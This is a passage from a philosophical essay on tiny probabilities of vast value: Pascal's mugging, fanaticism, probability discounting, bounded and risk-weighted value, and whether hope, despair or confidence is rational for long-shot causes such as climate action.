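| 1 | 2 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Each number from 2 to 98 | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 99 | 1 per cent | 2 per cent |

The only difference is that Risky moves 1 per cent of probability from saving one life to saving 99. Risky is therefore the better prospect overall, by a principle philosophers call *stochastic dominance*. If a rescue she can't affect should make no difference to her choice, Risky must also be better on its own. The same reasoning works with a chance of two in a trillion, as long as the prize and the range of possible results on the other planet are large enough.

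To resist this, the donor must either deny stochastic dominance or let events on the other planet influence her choice. Neither option is attractive, but the argument is less secure than it looks, because Kosonen shows that the principle about distant events contradicts stochastic dominance when extended to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. At least one of these two plausible ideas is therefore false as a general rule.

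Accepting fanaticism also creates problems. In the *St Petersburg game*, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and saves two lives if that happens on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every actual result is finite. A player who maximises expected value would therefore give up any result, however good, to play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory must either rank some gamble like this above every one of the gamble's possible outcomes or break an even more basic rule. They also show that a reckless person should prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, which brings back Pascal's original wager.

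Fanatics may not come out ahead even in the long run. In Kosonen's thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), Satan offers a bet on a coin every fifty years for a billion years. Heads brings more happy planets than anyone could count, and tails brings fifty years of agony for everyone on earth. The chance that the coin ever lands heads is far below one in a googolplex. If the prize is large enough, taking the bet each time maximizes expected value, but refusing is almost certain to turn out better over the billion years.

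### Ignoring chances below a threshold

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. Nick Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea, which Monton calls *Nicolausian discounting*. A person can discount an event in this way without believing it is impossible. She can give the mugger's claim a credence of one in 10 quadrillion rather than zero, as Cromwell's rule requires, and still ignore it when making plans.

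Smith argues that people with limited time cannot calculate every probability exactly, so any rule for decisions must allow a margin of error. Everyone agrees that we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, so with a margin of error we may also ignore those with a probability just above zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would need a margin too. If we may ignore chances below one in a million, we may also ignore chances below two in a million, then three, and eventually chances of any size.

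Monton argues from the fact that we only live once. A gambler with endless time can expect to win a very unlikely prize eventually, but nobody lives long enough to expect the same from the mugger's offer. Wilkinson thinks this argument has some force when a person is choosing for herself. He finds it weaker in morality, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of a great many people, and a policy that will almost certainly fail for any one of them may succeed for some.

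Any threshold is also hard to place. Beckstead and Thomas use one in 100,000 as an illustration. A person with that threshold ignores any chance of one in 100,000 or less, however large the prize, but will give up any certain good for a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 if the prize is large enough. The second gamble is hardly more sensible than the first. She must also prefer saving one life with a probability just above the threshold to saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it.

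Her answer may also depend on how finely she divides the outcomes. Suppose she has a free ticket in a draw that will send her on one of a million holidays, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If her threshold is higher than that, she ignores every holiday, and the ticket seems worthless. If she treats "a holiday" as one outcome, she is certain to get it.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a fix called *tail discounting*, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. The million holidays then keep most of their value, while the mugger's promise no longer counts. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind, including tail discounting, either brings back verdicts much like the fanatic's or produces preferences that form a cycle. He thinks letting the threshold vary with the context does not help.

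Small risks also add up when people repeat them. Suppose a safety check takes a train driver one minute, and skipping it has a one in 200,000 chance of killing somebody. A driver who ignores chances below one in 100,000 would skip it. If drivers across the network skip it 100,000 times a year in total, the chance that somebody dies as a result in a given year is about 39 per cent. The driver could avoid this by considering the whole series, but she would then need to know which series a decision belongs to, since almost any risk is part of some longer run. Yoaav Isaacs replied to Smith in a 2016 article, *Probabilities Cannot be Rationally Neglected*. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that when people consider a long series of choices together, all but the most risk-averse would want each choice to maximise expected value.

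Discounting can also cost a person money for nothing. Suppose someone who ignores chances below one in 1,000 has a ticket in a two-stage lottery. She has a one in four chance of reaching the second stage, where the ticket would have a one in 500 chance of winning £10 million. Her overall chance of winning is one in 2,000, so she treats the ticket as worthless. For £1, a dealer offers to replace it with a ticket that pays £1,000 if she reaches the second stage, and she accepts. If she reaches it, her old ticket has a one in 500 chance of winning, which is above her threshold and worth £20,000 in expectation, so she pays the dealer another £1 to swap back. She then holds the ticket she started with and is £2 poorer. If she does not reach the second stage, she has lost £1 and gained nothing.

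Her preference changed because she broke a principle called *Independence*, which requires that if one prospect is better than another, a one in four chance of the first is better than a one in four chance of the second. In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) considers several ways for a discounter to avoid such losses, such as resolving in advance never to swap back, but concludes that the problem still makes discounting less plausible.

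### Putting a limit on value

Another way to resist the mugger is to deny that value can grow without limit. If nothing can be worth more than saving a quadrillion lives, a one in 10 quadrillion chance is worth at most a tenth of a life, whatever he promises. The man with the devil's tickets could likewise say that after ten billion years of happiness, more years would add almost nothing.

A limit that is too high doesn't help, because a person will still pay most muggers, as Kosonen notes. But a low limit leads her to make odd choices about ordinary risks. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that ten billion happy years would come very close to the limit, and that a fair coin is tossed for two people. If it lands heads, the first gets ten billion happy years and the second gets 10⁸⁰. If it lands tails, the first suffers an hour of misery and the second suffers an hour and one second. On the bounded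 view, the first person has the better prospect, because the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years.

It is also unclear what counts towards the ceiling. If everything good that has ever happened counts, a very happy ancient Egypt would bring the world closer to the ceiling, and saving a life today would add less value. Wilkinson finds it absurd that a donor might need to study Egyptology before choosing a charity. The donor could instead count only the good she does herself, but then two donors could disagree about which of two rescues was better merely because one donor had already saved more people. According to Kosonen's thesis, a ceiling on total value can also lead a person to choose a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some.

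These problems are worse for suffering. If there is a limit on how bad things can get, then once enough people are in agony, another million victims would hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas doubt this limit even more than the limit on how good things can get, and its implication is particularly awkward for anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe.

### Weighting the risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps both the probabilities and the values, but changes how they combine. In her theory, a chance p of a good worth V, and otherwise nothing, is worth r(p) × V, where the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², and so treat a 1 per cent chance as one in 10,000, and a one-in-a-million chance as one in a trillion.

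This makes long shots much less attractive, but Beckstead and Thomas point out that it does not avoid fanaticism. The prize must be worth more than v/p² instead of v/p, and if value has no limit, the mugger can promise that too. To resist him, the cautious person must also limit value or let r be zero for small probabilities, which brings back the problems of a ceiling or a threshold. Buchak's rule also breaks Independence, and Kosonen says that much of her own discussion of money pumps extends to other views that break it.

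The rule gives extra weight to worse outcomes, which makes lost causes less attractive. Take a town with a 1 per cent risk of a flood that would destroy it. With r(p) = p², the town's prospects are worth 0.99², or 98.01 per cent, of what they would be if it were safe. Removing the risk therefore gains 1.99 per cent of the value at stake, about twice as much as on the expected-value rule. Now suppose the flood is certain, but an engineer can give the town a 1 per cent chance of escaping it. This gains only 0.01², or 0.01 per cent, of the value. Both actions raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, but under the rule the first is worth 199 times as much. A cautious person who follows this rule should therefore be willing to spend a lot to prevent unlikely disasters, but should think hard before joining a nearly hopeless cause.

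So none of these proposals removes the problem without creating another. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality. The debate also continues outside academic philosophy. In the last week of October 2025, the online forum LessWrong carried new posts on bounded utility and on thresholds for Pascal's mugging.

### Is a long-shot cause a mugging?

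People sometimes dismiss a cause as "Pascal's mugging" because it combines a low chance of success with high stakes. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 post defending a threshold below which probabilities can be ignored, criticises this use of the term. A 1 per cent chance of preventing a disaster is vastly larger than a chance of one in 10 quadrillion.

The evidence behind the chance also matters. An engineer who strengthens a dam against a flood expected once in 10,000 years can point to rainfall records and tests of the concrete. She knows that stronger concrete makes a collapse less likely, and the number of people living below the dam doesn't depend on whether anyone doubts her figures. The mugger offers only his word, and because he has a motive to lie, it is nearly worthless as evidence. He also chooses the size of the prize after hearing how much Pascal doubts him, which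 gives Pascal a good reason to lower his credence as the offer rises.

A known mechanism does not settle every case. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the scene to a pub, where a stranger tries to get Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future rather than magic. If the future may contain enough people, almost any act has some tiny chance of affecting an enormous number of them, and the expected-value rule gives that chance great weight. The stranger still has to show that buying the pint is more likely to help than to harm, which will be hard.

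Many people act on a tiny chance when they vote in a large election. Suppose 40 million other people vote in an election between two candidates, and a voter thinks her candidate is equally likely to get any number of those votes between 18 and 22 million. The chance of an exact tie is then about one in 4 million. If a coin toss would settle a tie, her vote would turn an even chance into a certain win, so it adds about one in 8 million to her candidate's overall chance of winning. Suppose also that the better candidate would benefit 60 million people by £100 each, or £6 billion. If that is her candidate, her vote is worth an expected £750 to the country, and voting takes her perhaps half an hour.

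Few people would call her a fanatic. Yet a person who ignored all chances below one in 100,000 would not vote unless she had another reason to. If 200,000 supporters of the same candidate did the same, together they would lower the candidate's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points. Kosonen's thesis discusses such conflicts between what each person should do and what the group should do as "each-we dilemmas".

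A discounter can avoid this by asking how much difference the whole group makes and counting her own contribution as a share of that difference. If 10,000 people working on a problem together raise the chance of avoiding a disaster by one percentage point, each adds one in a million on average. The last person to join may add much more or much less, as the railway volunteers showed. She then has to decide who belongs to the group, but in an election or a campaign there is usually a reasonable answer.

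The mugger can't use the same defence. Suppose 10 quadrillion people each received an offer like Pascal's. If the offers were independent, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one was genuine. But they all depend on whether the Seventh Dimension exists. If it doesn't, every mugger who claims to come from it is lying, so extra victims hardly raise the chance that anyone gets paid. Votes for a candidate, by contrast, add up to a total that decides the election.

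We can tell whether a cause is more like voting or Pascal's mugging by asking how likely everyone working on it is to succeed together, and what evidence supports that estimate. A campaigner who adds one in a million to the chance of success of a movement that has a few per cent chance is in much the same position as a voter. If the whole movement has a one in a trillion chance, dividing the work among more people will not help.

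### One in a hundred, a million and a trillion

Suppose an epidemic will kill a billion people, and a project has some chance of stopping it. A donor could instead save lives for certain at $2,000 each, the price in Wilkinson's example. The table shows the most she should pay for the project on each view. The final column is for 10²⁴ lives at stake, which might be the case if a catastrophe also prevented a vast number of future people from existing.

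| | 1 per cent | One in a million | One in a trillion | One in a trillion, with 10²⁴ lives at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected value, no limit on value** | $20 billion | $2 million | $2 | $2 quadrillion |
| **Threshold at one in 100,000** | $20 billion | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| **Value limited to a quadrillion lives** | about $20 billion | about $2 million | about $2 | at most $2 million |
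| **Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p²** | $200 million | $2 | practically nothing | $2,000 |

At 1 per cent, every view recommends a large effort, so a patient or campaigner with those odds does not have to settle the dispute over fanaticism. The risk-weighted figure is a hundred times lower than the others, but it would still pay for a serious project. (If the epidemic were unlikely to begin with, and the project removed the remaining 1 per cent risk, the same rule would allow almost $40 billion.)

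At one in a million, the views disagree about an ordinary donation. A person who maximises expected value should pay up to $2 million, while someone who ignores small chances should pay nothing, unless she counts the project as part of a larger effort with a better chance. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, identifies another problem with excluding unlikely possibilities, which is that people who do so become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. On the threshold view in the table, the donor would have no reason to prefer a project with a one in a million chance to one with a one in a trillion chance, although the first is a million times more likely to save a billion people.

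At a chance of one in a trillion, no view in the table supports paying more than $2 to save a billion people. The fanatic's answer becomes extreme only in the last column, where the same chance is worth $2 quadrillion, more than all the money in the world. That figure depends on a probability that nobody can measure and an estimate of 10²⁴ future lives. If the donor has overestimated the number of lives by a factor of a quadrillion, the most she should pay falls to $2.

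## Can one keep hoping without raising the probability, and is despair ever right?

A campaigner can decide that a 1 per cent chance of success is worth a year of her time and still find, after a few months, that she can't face another meeting. People who urge her to believe in victory are usually trying to help her keep going, and they assume that she must think victory more likely to do so. But she may need only hope, and most philosophers think that a person can hope for something she doesn't expect.

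Philosophers usually start from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) calls the "standard account", on which to hope for an outcome is to desire it and believe it possible. An optimist also thinks the outcome is more likely than not, or at least more likely than the evidence leads other people to think. Jackson (2023), in *Faithfully Taking Pascal's Wager*, notes that someone with a picnic planned can hope for a dry day when the chance of rain is 95 per cent. Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, points out that a fan watching a replay of a match she knows her team won can enjoy it but can't hope that they win. Hope therefore requires a credence above 0 and below 1, and on the standard account any credence in that range will do.

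The standard account of hope is too broad. It implies that a cancer patient hopes to live five years if she wants to and gives herself a 5 per cent chance, even on the nights when she lies awake in despair.

### Same odds, different outlook

Two prisoners long to be free, and both put their chance of getting out at 2 per cent. One spends the evening planning his first meal outside, while the other thinks about how small 2 per cent is. The standard account describes them both as hoping, because they have the same desire and the same credence.

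Meirav (2009), in *The nature of hope*, argued that any account of hope based only on a person's attitudes to the outcome will mistake some cases of despair for hope. He added an attitude to an *external factor*, something outside the person's control on which he thinks the outcome depends, such as nature, fate or God. On his account, a prisoner who sees the parole board as on his side hopes, while one who doesn't despairs. But this attitude may not be separate from credence, because a friendly board is normally a reason to expect parole. If both prisoners still put the chance at 2 per cent after counting everything they know about the board, the hopeful one's good opinion of it must be something other than a forecast, perhaps a kind of trust.

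The philosopher Adrienne Martin compares two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, who have joined a trial of a drug with less than a 1 per cent chance of curing them. Bess says the bare possibility of a cure keeps her going. Alan stresses how improbable a cure is, and seldom mentions his hope when he explains his decisions or moods. Martin thinks the difference is that Bess treats her wish for a cure as a reason to make plans and feel cheerful, and regards a chance of under 1 per cent as good enough to permit that. Alan accepts the same figure but doesn't think it permits as much.

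Bess's credence is no higher than Alan's, but she can still go wrong. A chance of just under 1 per cent may be enough to justify joining a trial with mild side effects, but not nearly enough to justify selling her house to pay for one. She has to compare the added chance with the downsides, as the railway committee did.

Luc Bovens adds *mental imaging*. Someone who hopes spends time and energy picturing the outcome, as a captured soldier might picture the coming weeks passing without torture. In Andrew Chignell's theory, the hopeful prisoner focuses his attention on the fact that freedom is possible and would be good, while the despairing one focuses on how unlikely it is. Neither theory requires a change of credence. In practice, mental imaging may be the riskiest of these additions, because an outcome can easily start to seem likelier after someone has pictured it many times. It also doesn't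 fully separate hope from despair, because a person may torment himself by picturing a life he thinks he will never have.

No replacement for the standard theory has won general agreement. Dentsoras (2026) still finds it too loose, in part because it counts mere expectation as hope, while Michael Milona defends a revised version. For a lost cause, it matters more that all these theories allow one prisoner to hope and the other not to, even when both put their chances at 2 per cent and neither is mistaken.

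### Keeping going

Pettit starts with the example of a couple who agree a price of $100,000 with builders to renovate their house. A sensible friend tells them to plan everything else as though the bill will be $110,000. They keep their real belief about the bill but put it "offline", in Pettit's word, and choose furniture and design based on the higher figure. This protects them if the bill overruns.

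What Pettit calls substantial hope works in the same way against a different danger, losing heart. A person with little confidence in an outcome may stop trying to bring it about. Even if she can't influence it, as with some illnesses, she may stop doing other things still within her power. To avoid this, a hopeful person acts as if the outcome will happen, or has a good chance of happening. This is acceptance, adopted for the sake of morale. Pettit calls it "cognitive resolve" and compares it to making a plan for the evening and then not reopening the question every ten minutes.

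Pettit's kind of resolve can also make success more likely. Estimates rise and fall with the news, and a campaigner whose effort rose and fell with them would get little done. Suppose a reform has a 5 per cent chance of passing if she works for it for two years, and none if she stops sooner. She knows that if she reconsiders after every setback, she has only a 40 per cent chance of lasting that long. With resolve, she has an 80 per cent chance. Resolve therefore raises the reform's overall chance from 2 per cent to 4. This doesn't require her to believe anything that the evidence doesn't support, because her credence that the reform will pass *if she lasts two years* is 5 per cent in both cases.

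The builder's advice, however, is safer than the hopeful version. If the couple plan for $110,000 and the bill is $100,000, they have $10,000 left over, but a patient who acts in every respect as though she will recover doesn't write a will. Pettit describes the hopeful outlook as shaping a person's attitudes and her conduct in other matters, which seems too broad for a cause with a 5 per cent chance. The campaigner would do better to use the hopeful assumption only when deciding whether to turn up and how hard to work, and to use her real credence when signing a mortgage.

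She also needs some point at which she lets evidence count again. Pettit wants the hopeful assumption to hold steady while the evidence fluctuates, but sometimes the evidence changes for good. The railway committee could agree to ignore rumours and take fresh legal advice every six months. If that advice put the chance that the decision was still open below 0.6 per cent, the members would stop.

### Betting at one in a hundred

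Jackson applies similar ideas to Pascal's wager. She distinguishes a *doxastic wager*, in which a person believes in God or takes steps to believe, from an *acceptance wager*, in which the person acts as if God exists by praying, going to church and reading scripture. She then considers someone whose credence in God's existence is 0.01.

Such a person probably can't have faith. On Jackson's account, someone has faith if she wants the thing to be true, has a reasonably favourable view of its likelihood, is committed to it and doesn't give up at the first contrary evidence. A fan who has faith that her friend's basketball team will win should lose that faith if she hears that all five starting players are injured and out of the game. She can still hope, because hope requires only the desire and a credence above zero. For a hope that shapes someone's life, Jackson also requires commitment. A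 person can therefore take the acceptance wager, organise her life around it and still put the probability at one in a hundred.

This partly answers a complaint by William James, who thought that faith adopted after a "mechanical calculation" would lack the "inner soul" of real faith, and that God might enjoy turning such people away. Jackson replies that the wagerer may be moved by how good it would be to know God, which is a respectable motive. It is harder to say whether God would accept hope in place of belief, but Jackson argues that nobody is sure what salvation requires and that a hopeful commitment at least improves the odds.

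A political campaigner doesn't have that worry, so the acceptance wager suits a cause better than it suits Pascal. But Pascal wanted his critic to come to believe in God by acting as a believer would. If the campaigner came to believe in victory in the same way, without also learning something that supported the belief, her belief would be distorted.

Catherine Rioux argues that someone can seriously decide to do something difficult while only hoping that he will succeed. Some people doubt this, because they think that seriously committing to a goal requires believing that one will reach it. On their view, a man who decides to give up drinking after six failed attempts must believe that he will succeed, against the evidence of those failures. Rioux replies that hope is enough, because it can motivate and make sense of the same steps that belief would, such as pouring away the whisky and telling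 his friends.

Philosophers disagree about whether hope adds any motive of its own or merely passes on the force of the desire inside it. The advice to inflate one's credence looks unnecessary either way. If the desire does all the work, the campaigner's wish to save the railway is already what gets her to meetings. If hope adds something, she can have it at 1 per cent. (An exception might be a task that people perform better when they are confident.)

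In *Mobilizing Hope*, a book about climate change and poverty, the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf writes that "Hope does not require optimism" (quoted in Lenzi, *Hope, Pessimism, and the Shape of a Just Climate Future*), but he also wants hope to be supported by evidence. André (2022), in *Climate Hope*, a review of the book, explains that Moellendorf looks for "hope-makers", facts that show an outcome is possible and also make it more likely. The falling price of renewable energy might be one, and a campaigner who becomes more confident because of it is responding reasonably to evidence. André suspects that Moellendorf is sometimes too optimistic about technology, for instance in assuming that economies can keep growing while their emissions fall.

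### Can one person make a difference to the climate?

In *Climate Change: Against Despair* (2014), Catriona McKinnon treats despair as the opposite of hope. For her, hope requires a belief that the outcome could really come about, given what the hoper knows about the world. Someone who longs to live forever but knows that humans can't is a fantasist. A person despairs when she comes to think that her goal is impossible, and is strictly a pessimist if she thinks it only extremely unlikely. But McKinnon observes that a judgement of impossibility often turns out on inspection to be a judgement of extreme improbability, so she uses "despair" for both.

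A chance above zero is not enough to show that despair is wrong. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million has obeyed Cromwell's rule and may still despair.

McKinnon's paper concerns people who know about climate change and want to stop it, but don't cut their own emissions because they think nothing they do will make a difference. She first argues that this thought leads to a contradiction. If turning up my thermostat today contributes nothing to climate change, then neither did turning it up yesterday, and neither did any other single act by anyone in history. But people caused the present warming, so some of their acts must have contributed.

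McKinnon recognises that a well-informed person can escape by saying that her emissions add something to the total, but too little to make matters perceptibly worse. She answers with a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A victim is wired to a machine with a thousand switches. He feels no pain with none of them on and is in agony with all of them on, yet each switch supposedly raises the current too little for him to notice. Kagan denies that this is possible. If every state felt just like the one before, the victim would still say he felt no pain at the thousandth switch, so at least one switch must make a difference he can feel. McKinnon concludes that at least one emission must have made the climate perceptibly worse, and that the next one to do so could be mine.

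The argument works better for pain than for the climate, because in the climate case there is no victim to ask. "The climate has clearly changed" is vague in the same way as "this is a heap". A heap of sand can disappear one grain at a time without any single grain making a difference worth caring about.

Suppose, though, that the climate does have thresholds. A sea wall will fail once total emissions pass some unknown level, which is equally likely to be any tonne within a range of a billion tonnes, and the total will end up somewhere in that range. A household that saves one tonne then has a one in a billion chance of preventing the flood. If the flood would cost £50 billion, saving that tonne is worth an expected £50. The household should do it if it costs £20, for the same reason that people vote. But one in a billion is surely an extreme improbability, so by McKinnon's definition the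 household may despair of preventing the flood. She writes that because it is *possible* that I make a difference, I ought to replace despair with hope, but on her definition that possibility isn't enough to rule out despair.

She could reply that the goal is to make some difference, however small. Each tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet very slightly, so a person who saves one can be practically certain of making some difference. But people don't hope for what they are already sure of. They hope for, and despair of, a difference big enough to matter to them. McKinnon allows that someone may be right to despair of making *much* difference, and says that this doesn't justify despair of making *any*. That is true, but despair of making much difference is the kind that troubles people.

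Other people say that they are unable to change. McKinnon borrows David Estlund's definition, on which a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. A man who can't bring himself to stop flying may therefore still be able to stop. Blaming human nature doesn't excuse him either. Estlund imagines people queuing to ask whether their selfishness excuses them. The answer is no for Bill, Nina and Kim, and it would still be no if everyone on earth joined the queue. This part of the argument is stronger. It removes an excuse for not trying to cut one's own emissions, though it can't show how much good the cut will do.

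McKinnon doesn't think despair is always a mistake. She thinks anyone who hopes to stop climate change single-handed should despair of doing so, and that people who give up on an impossible goal are often better off. She also mentions someone who despairs of a goal but keeps working for it because of a promise to a loved one, now dead, never to give up.

### When despair fits the facts

A climber stuck on a narrow ledge is in real danger, so her fear *fits* the situation, but it isn't *useful* if it makes her legs shake. Fear can also be useful without fitting, as it would be if someone offered her £100 to be afraid of a harmless spider.

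Chomsky warns that people who assume there is no hope guarantee failure, and McKinnon claims that hope helps people to succeed. Both points concern the usefulness of hope, so even if both are right, a despairing person may have seen her situation accurately.

Jakob Huber's "Hope from Despair" (2023) defends one kind of despair, mostly because it is useful. Nguyen, in *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown*, sets out Huber's distinctions:

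- **Episodic despair** is temporary and leaves room for hope to return.
- **Fundamental despair** is a general loss of any ground for hope, a sense that "nothing we do makes any difference".
- **Resignative despair** is a desire for something that one believes to be impossible.

Huber thinks that only episodic despair is justifiable, and only so far as it helps people to hope well. It can correct an inflated estimate, unsettle someone who is waiting complacently for new technology, or loosen a fixation on a single goal, such as limiting global warming to 1.5°C. In 2022, André presented Moellendorf's argument that uncertainty still left room to hope for that target. Lenzi later called the window "effectively closed", and Nguyen reports a twelve-month period that averaged 1.52°C, though one such year doesn't show that the target has been missed, since it concerns a longer average. A campaigner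 who despairs of 1.5°C may turn to protecting the people whom the extra warming will harm, or to keeping the total below 2°C, which she may never get round to if she refuses to despair of the first target.

Anh-Quân Nguyen thinks that Huber and McKinnon concede too little. He treats emotions as representations of the world that can be accurate or inaccurate. Anger represents an injustice, and despair represents a situation in which people lack *agency*, the power to intervene effectively. He grants McKinnon that individual acts make a difference, but argues that despair about the climate can still be accurate because the structure of the problem undermines agency in other ways.

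Nguyen takes most of these from Stephen Gardiner, who called climate change a "perfect moral storm". The gases from a flight between Edinburgh and Berlin may do damage on a Pacific island, perhaps centuries from now, so the passenger can't say whom she has harmed or when. The numbers of dead and displaced people are too large to weigh against a slice of cheese. All this makes self-deception easy, and institutions built for other purposes respond badly. Nguyen concludes that even fundamental despair is a fitting response.

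That last step is doubtful. Gardiner's points show that people's agency is weak and hard to exercise, and weakness comes in degrees. Nguyen has granted that some acts make a difference, so fundamental despair can't be accurate if it represents the world as one where nothing we do makes any difference. He could say instead that despair represents agency as badly damaged. Despair would then fit the climate crisis quite well, but it would no longer be the state Huber called fundamental.

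Menges and Altehenger (2025), in *The Value of Climate Despair*, avoid this difficulty by focusing more on despair over the harm itself, and over humanity's failure to prevent it, than on anyone's sense of powerlessness. They describe despair as an intense and painful emotion that represents a great loss as certain, very likely or already past. Their examples include a woman from the Pacific atoll of Kiritimati, who expects rising seas to drive her from her home, and the floods around Valencia in October 2024, which killed more than 200 people. In one nursing home the water rose so fast that the staff could not get everyone out, and six people died.

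On this account, despair can be fitting even when there is still something to do. If the woman from Kiritimati correctly believes that her island has a 3 per cent chance, her despair is fitting because the loss would be enormous and is very likely. She doesn't have to round 3 per cent down to zero. If the true chance were 60 per cent, she would be mistaken about the facts, and evidence could correct her.

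Menges and Altehenger also defend despair over what is already lost, which Huber calls resignative. Huber cites an argument that such despair is irrational. In its example, a diner who hoped for sea bass and learns that the market had none should simply order something else. Menges and Altehenger reply that this may be true of a meal, but that it would be rather frightening if someone who had lost their family and the house they built together in a flood woke the next morning with a new set of preferences.

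Menges and Altehenger find several things of value in such despair, though they don't claim that anyone *should* feel it. Feeling despair is a way of grasping how bad something is, as grief is for a death, and a person who coldly notes the loss has missed part of it. Despair also shows other people, and the person herself, what she cares about. More tentatively, they suggest that it gives people a pause in which to rethink their goals. Studies of sadness suggest that sad people deliberate longer and rely less on stereotypes, and despair may work in a similar way. They call this suggestion informed armchair thinking, which seems right, since a mild sadness and a despair that keeps someone in bed for a month could have very different effects.

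### Fitting but unhelpful

Menges and Altehenger answer the usual objection to despair, that it makes people stop acting, by arguing that it doesn't always do so. The sociologist Deborah Gould found that widespread despair came before and accompanied the rise of militant AIDS activism in the United States in the mid-1980s, and she thinks it pushed people to try riskier tactics. In three studies of people who supported racial equality and climate justice, Lucy Bird and colleagues found that those who felt more political despair also took more part in conventional action, such as petitions and peaceful marches. This correlation doesn't show that despair caused the action, since people who care most about a cause may be more likely both to despair and to act.

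Nguyen turns to older cases. Some of the Jews who fought in the Warsaw Ghetto in 1943 knew that they would die, and chose to die fighting. In 1876 the Sioux under Sitting Bull destroyed a force led by General Custer, although they had little prospect of eventually stopping the United States. Nguyen suspects that despair moved at least some of these people, but admits that he can't be sure. The cases show that people can resist without expecting to win, but not that these people resisted because they despaired. Some may have hoped for smaller things, such as a few more weeks or a place in history.

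If despair is sometimes fitting but usually gets in the way, it raises a conflict similar to one that the philosopher Amia Srinivasan discussed about anger at injustice. She argued that showing anger to be counterproductive doesn't show it to be mistaken, and that no one has explained why usefulness should always take priority. Nguyen applies this to despair. He describes a scientist who has presented the evidence to world leaders for years and feels increasingly desperate, but knows that they will ignore her if she sounds it. She has to choose between responding to the facts as they deserve and being effective. Srinivasan calls this conflict *affective injustice* when it falls on people whom others have already wronged. Young people did less than almost anyone to cause climate change, yet about 44 per cent reported despair over it in a survey Nguyen cites of 10,000 young people in ten countries.

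Nguyen allows that usefulness may take priority, given how urgent the problem is. But someone who wants the scientist to keep going could at least give her the right reason. Despair may be wearing her out, or her audience may listen for longer if she hides it. But if she has the probabilities right and the losses are as large as she thinks, she is not being irrational, and she would probably recognize that the accusation is false.

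The cancer patient may not have to choose between hope and despair as often as this suggests. She can despair on Sunday night over the years she will probably lose, and go to the hospital on Monday morning hoping to be one of the lucky 5 per cent. On Huber's view she can't feel both at once, but she can feel one after the other without changing her estimate of her chances.

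## What if confidence itself makes success more likely?

A patient can hope while keeping her estimate at 5 per cent, and the accurate estimate does her no harm as long as it doesn't affect her chances. William James describes a case in which a person's estimate does affect his chances. He imagines being stuck on a climb in the Alps, able to escape only by a terrible leap. He has never made such a jump, so he has no evidence that he can. If he feels hopeful and confident, the feeling steadies his feet, and he may manage what would otherwise have been impossible. But if he is afraid, or has just read Clifford and thinks it sinful to act on an untested assumption, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in a moment of despair and falls.

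The climber appears in James's essay *The Sentiment of Rationality*. James thought that wisdom in such cases was "clearly to believe what one desires", because believing it helps to bring it about. The psychologists Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) quote that line in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* before reporting experiments on whether optimism helps.

### Two climbers

How far the example supports James depends on how the chance of success changes with confidence. Let c be the climber's credence that he will land safely, and suppose his real chance is

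0.1 + 0.5c

A second climber's legs work differently. His chance is 0.1 if his credence is below 0.5, and 0.8 if it is 0.5 or more.

| Credence in landing safely | First climber's real chance | Second climber's real chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.8 |

For the first climber, only a credence of 0.2 is accurate, because c = 0.1 + 0.5c has no other solution. If he believes 0.9, his real chance is 0.55, nearly three times what it would be at 0.2, but he is still overconfident by 35 percentage points. He can keep this benefit only if he stops checking his credence for accuracy, because each correction also lowers his chance. If he lowers his credence to 0.55, his chance drops to 0.375. If he then lowers it to 0.375, his chance drops to about 0.29, and so on toward 0.2.

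The overconfidence does no harm if the leap is his only way out. But he might also be able to wait on the ledge, with a 60 per cent chance of rescue. At a credence of 0.9 he would jump, and give up a 60 per cent chance for a 55 per cent one. He can also choose badly with an accurate credence. If the chance of rescue were 40 per cent, a climber who put the leap at 0.2 would wait, although a confident jump would give him a 55 per cent chance. He needs to know his chance *if he jumps confidently*, which is 0.55. He can work that out calmly beforehand, without being overconfident, and then decide whether to work himself up for the jump.

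The second climber is better off. If he expects to fall, with a credence of 0.1, he is right. If he is fairly sure of landing, with a credence of 0.8, he is also right. Neither belief gives him a reason to revise it when he learns how his legs work. Until he makes up his mind, no fact about the gap or his fitness settles which of the two he should hold, so he can choose the one that gets him home without going against his evidence. (Clifford's shipowner had no such excuse, since his confidence did nothing for the ship.)

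We seldom have a formula for real cases, but a simple test distinguishes the two climbers. More than one credence can be accurate only if, over some range, the chance of success rises at least as fast as the credence. The first climber's chance rises only half as fast. If 20 extra percentage points of confidence add three points to the chance of success, confidence helps a little, but only one credence is accurate and any higher credence overestimates the chance.

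### Choosing a credence for its effects

The philosopher Hilary Greaves examined cases of this kind in "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013). In one, a man's chance of leaping across a chasm always equals his credence that he will make it, so any credence would be accurate. Greaves asked whether a rational credence is the one that best serves the goal of accuracy, much as a rational act is the one that best serves the agent's other goals. This view seems to cause problems only when credences affect the things they are about.

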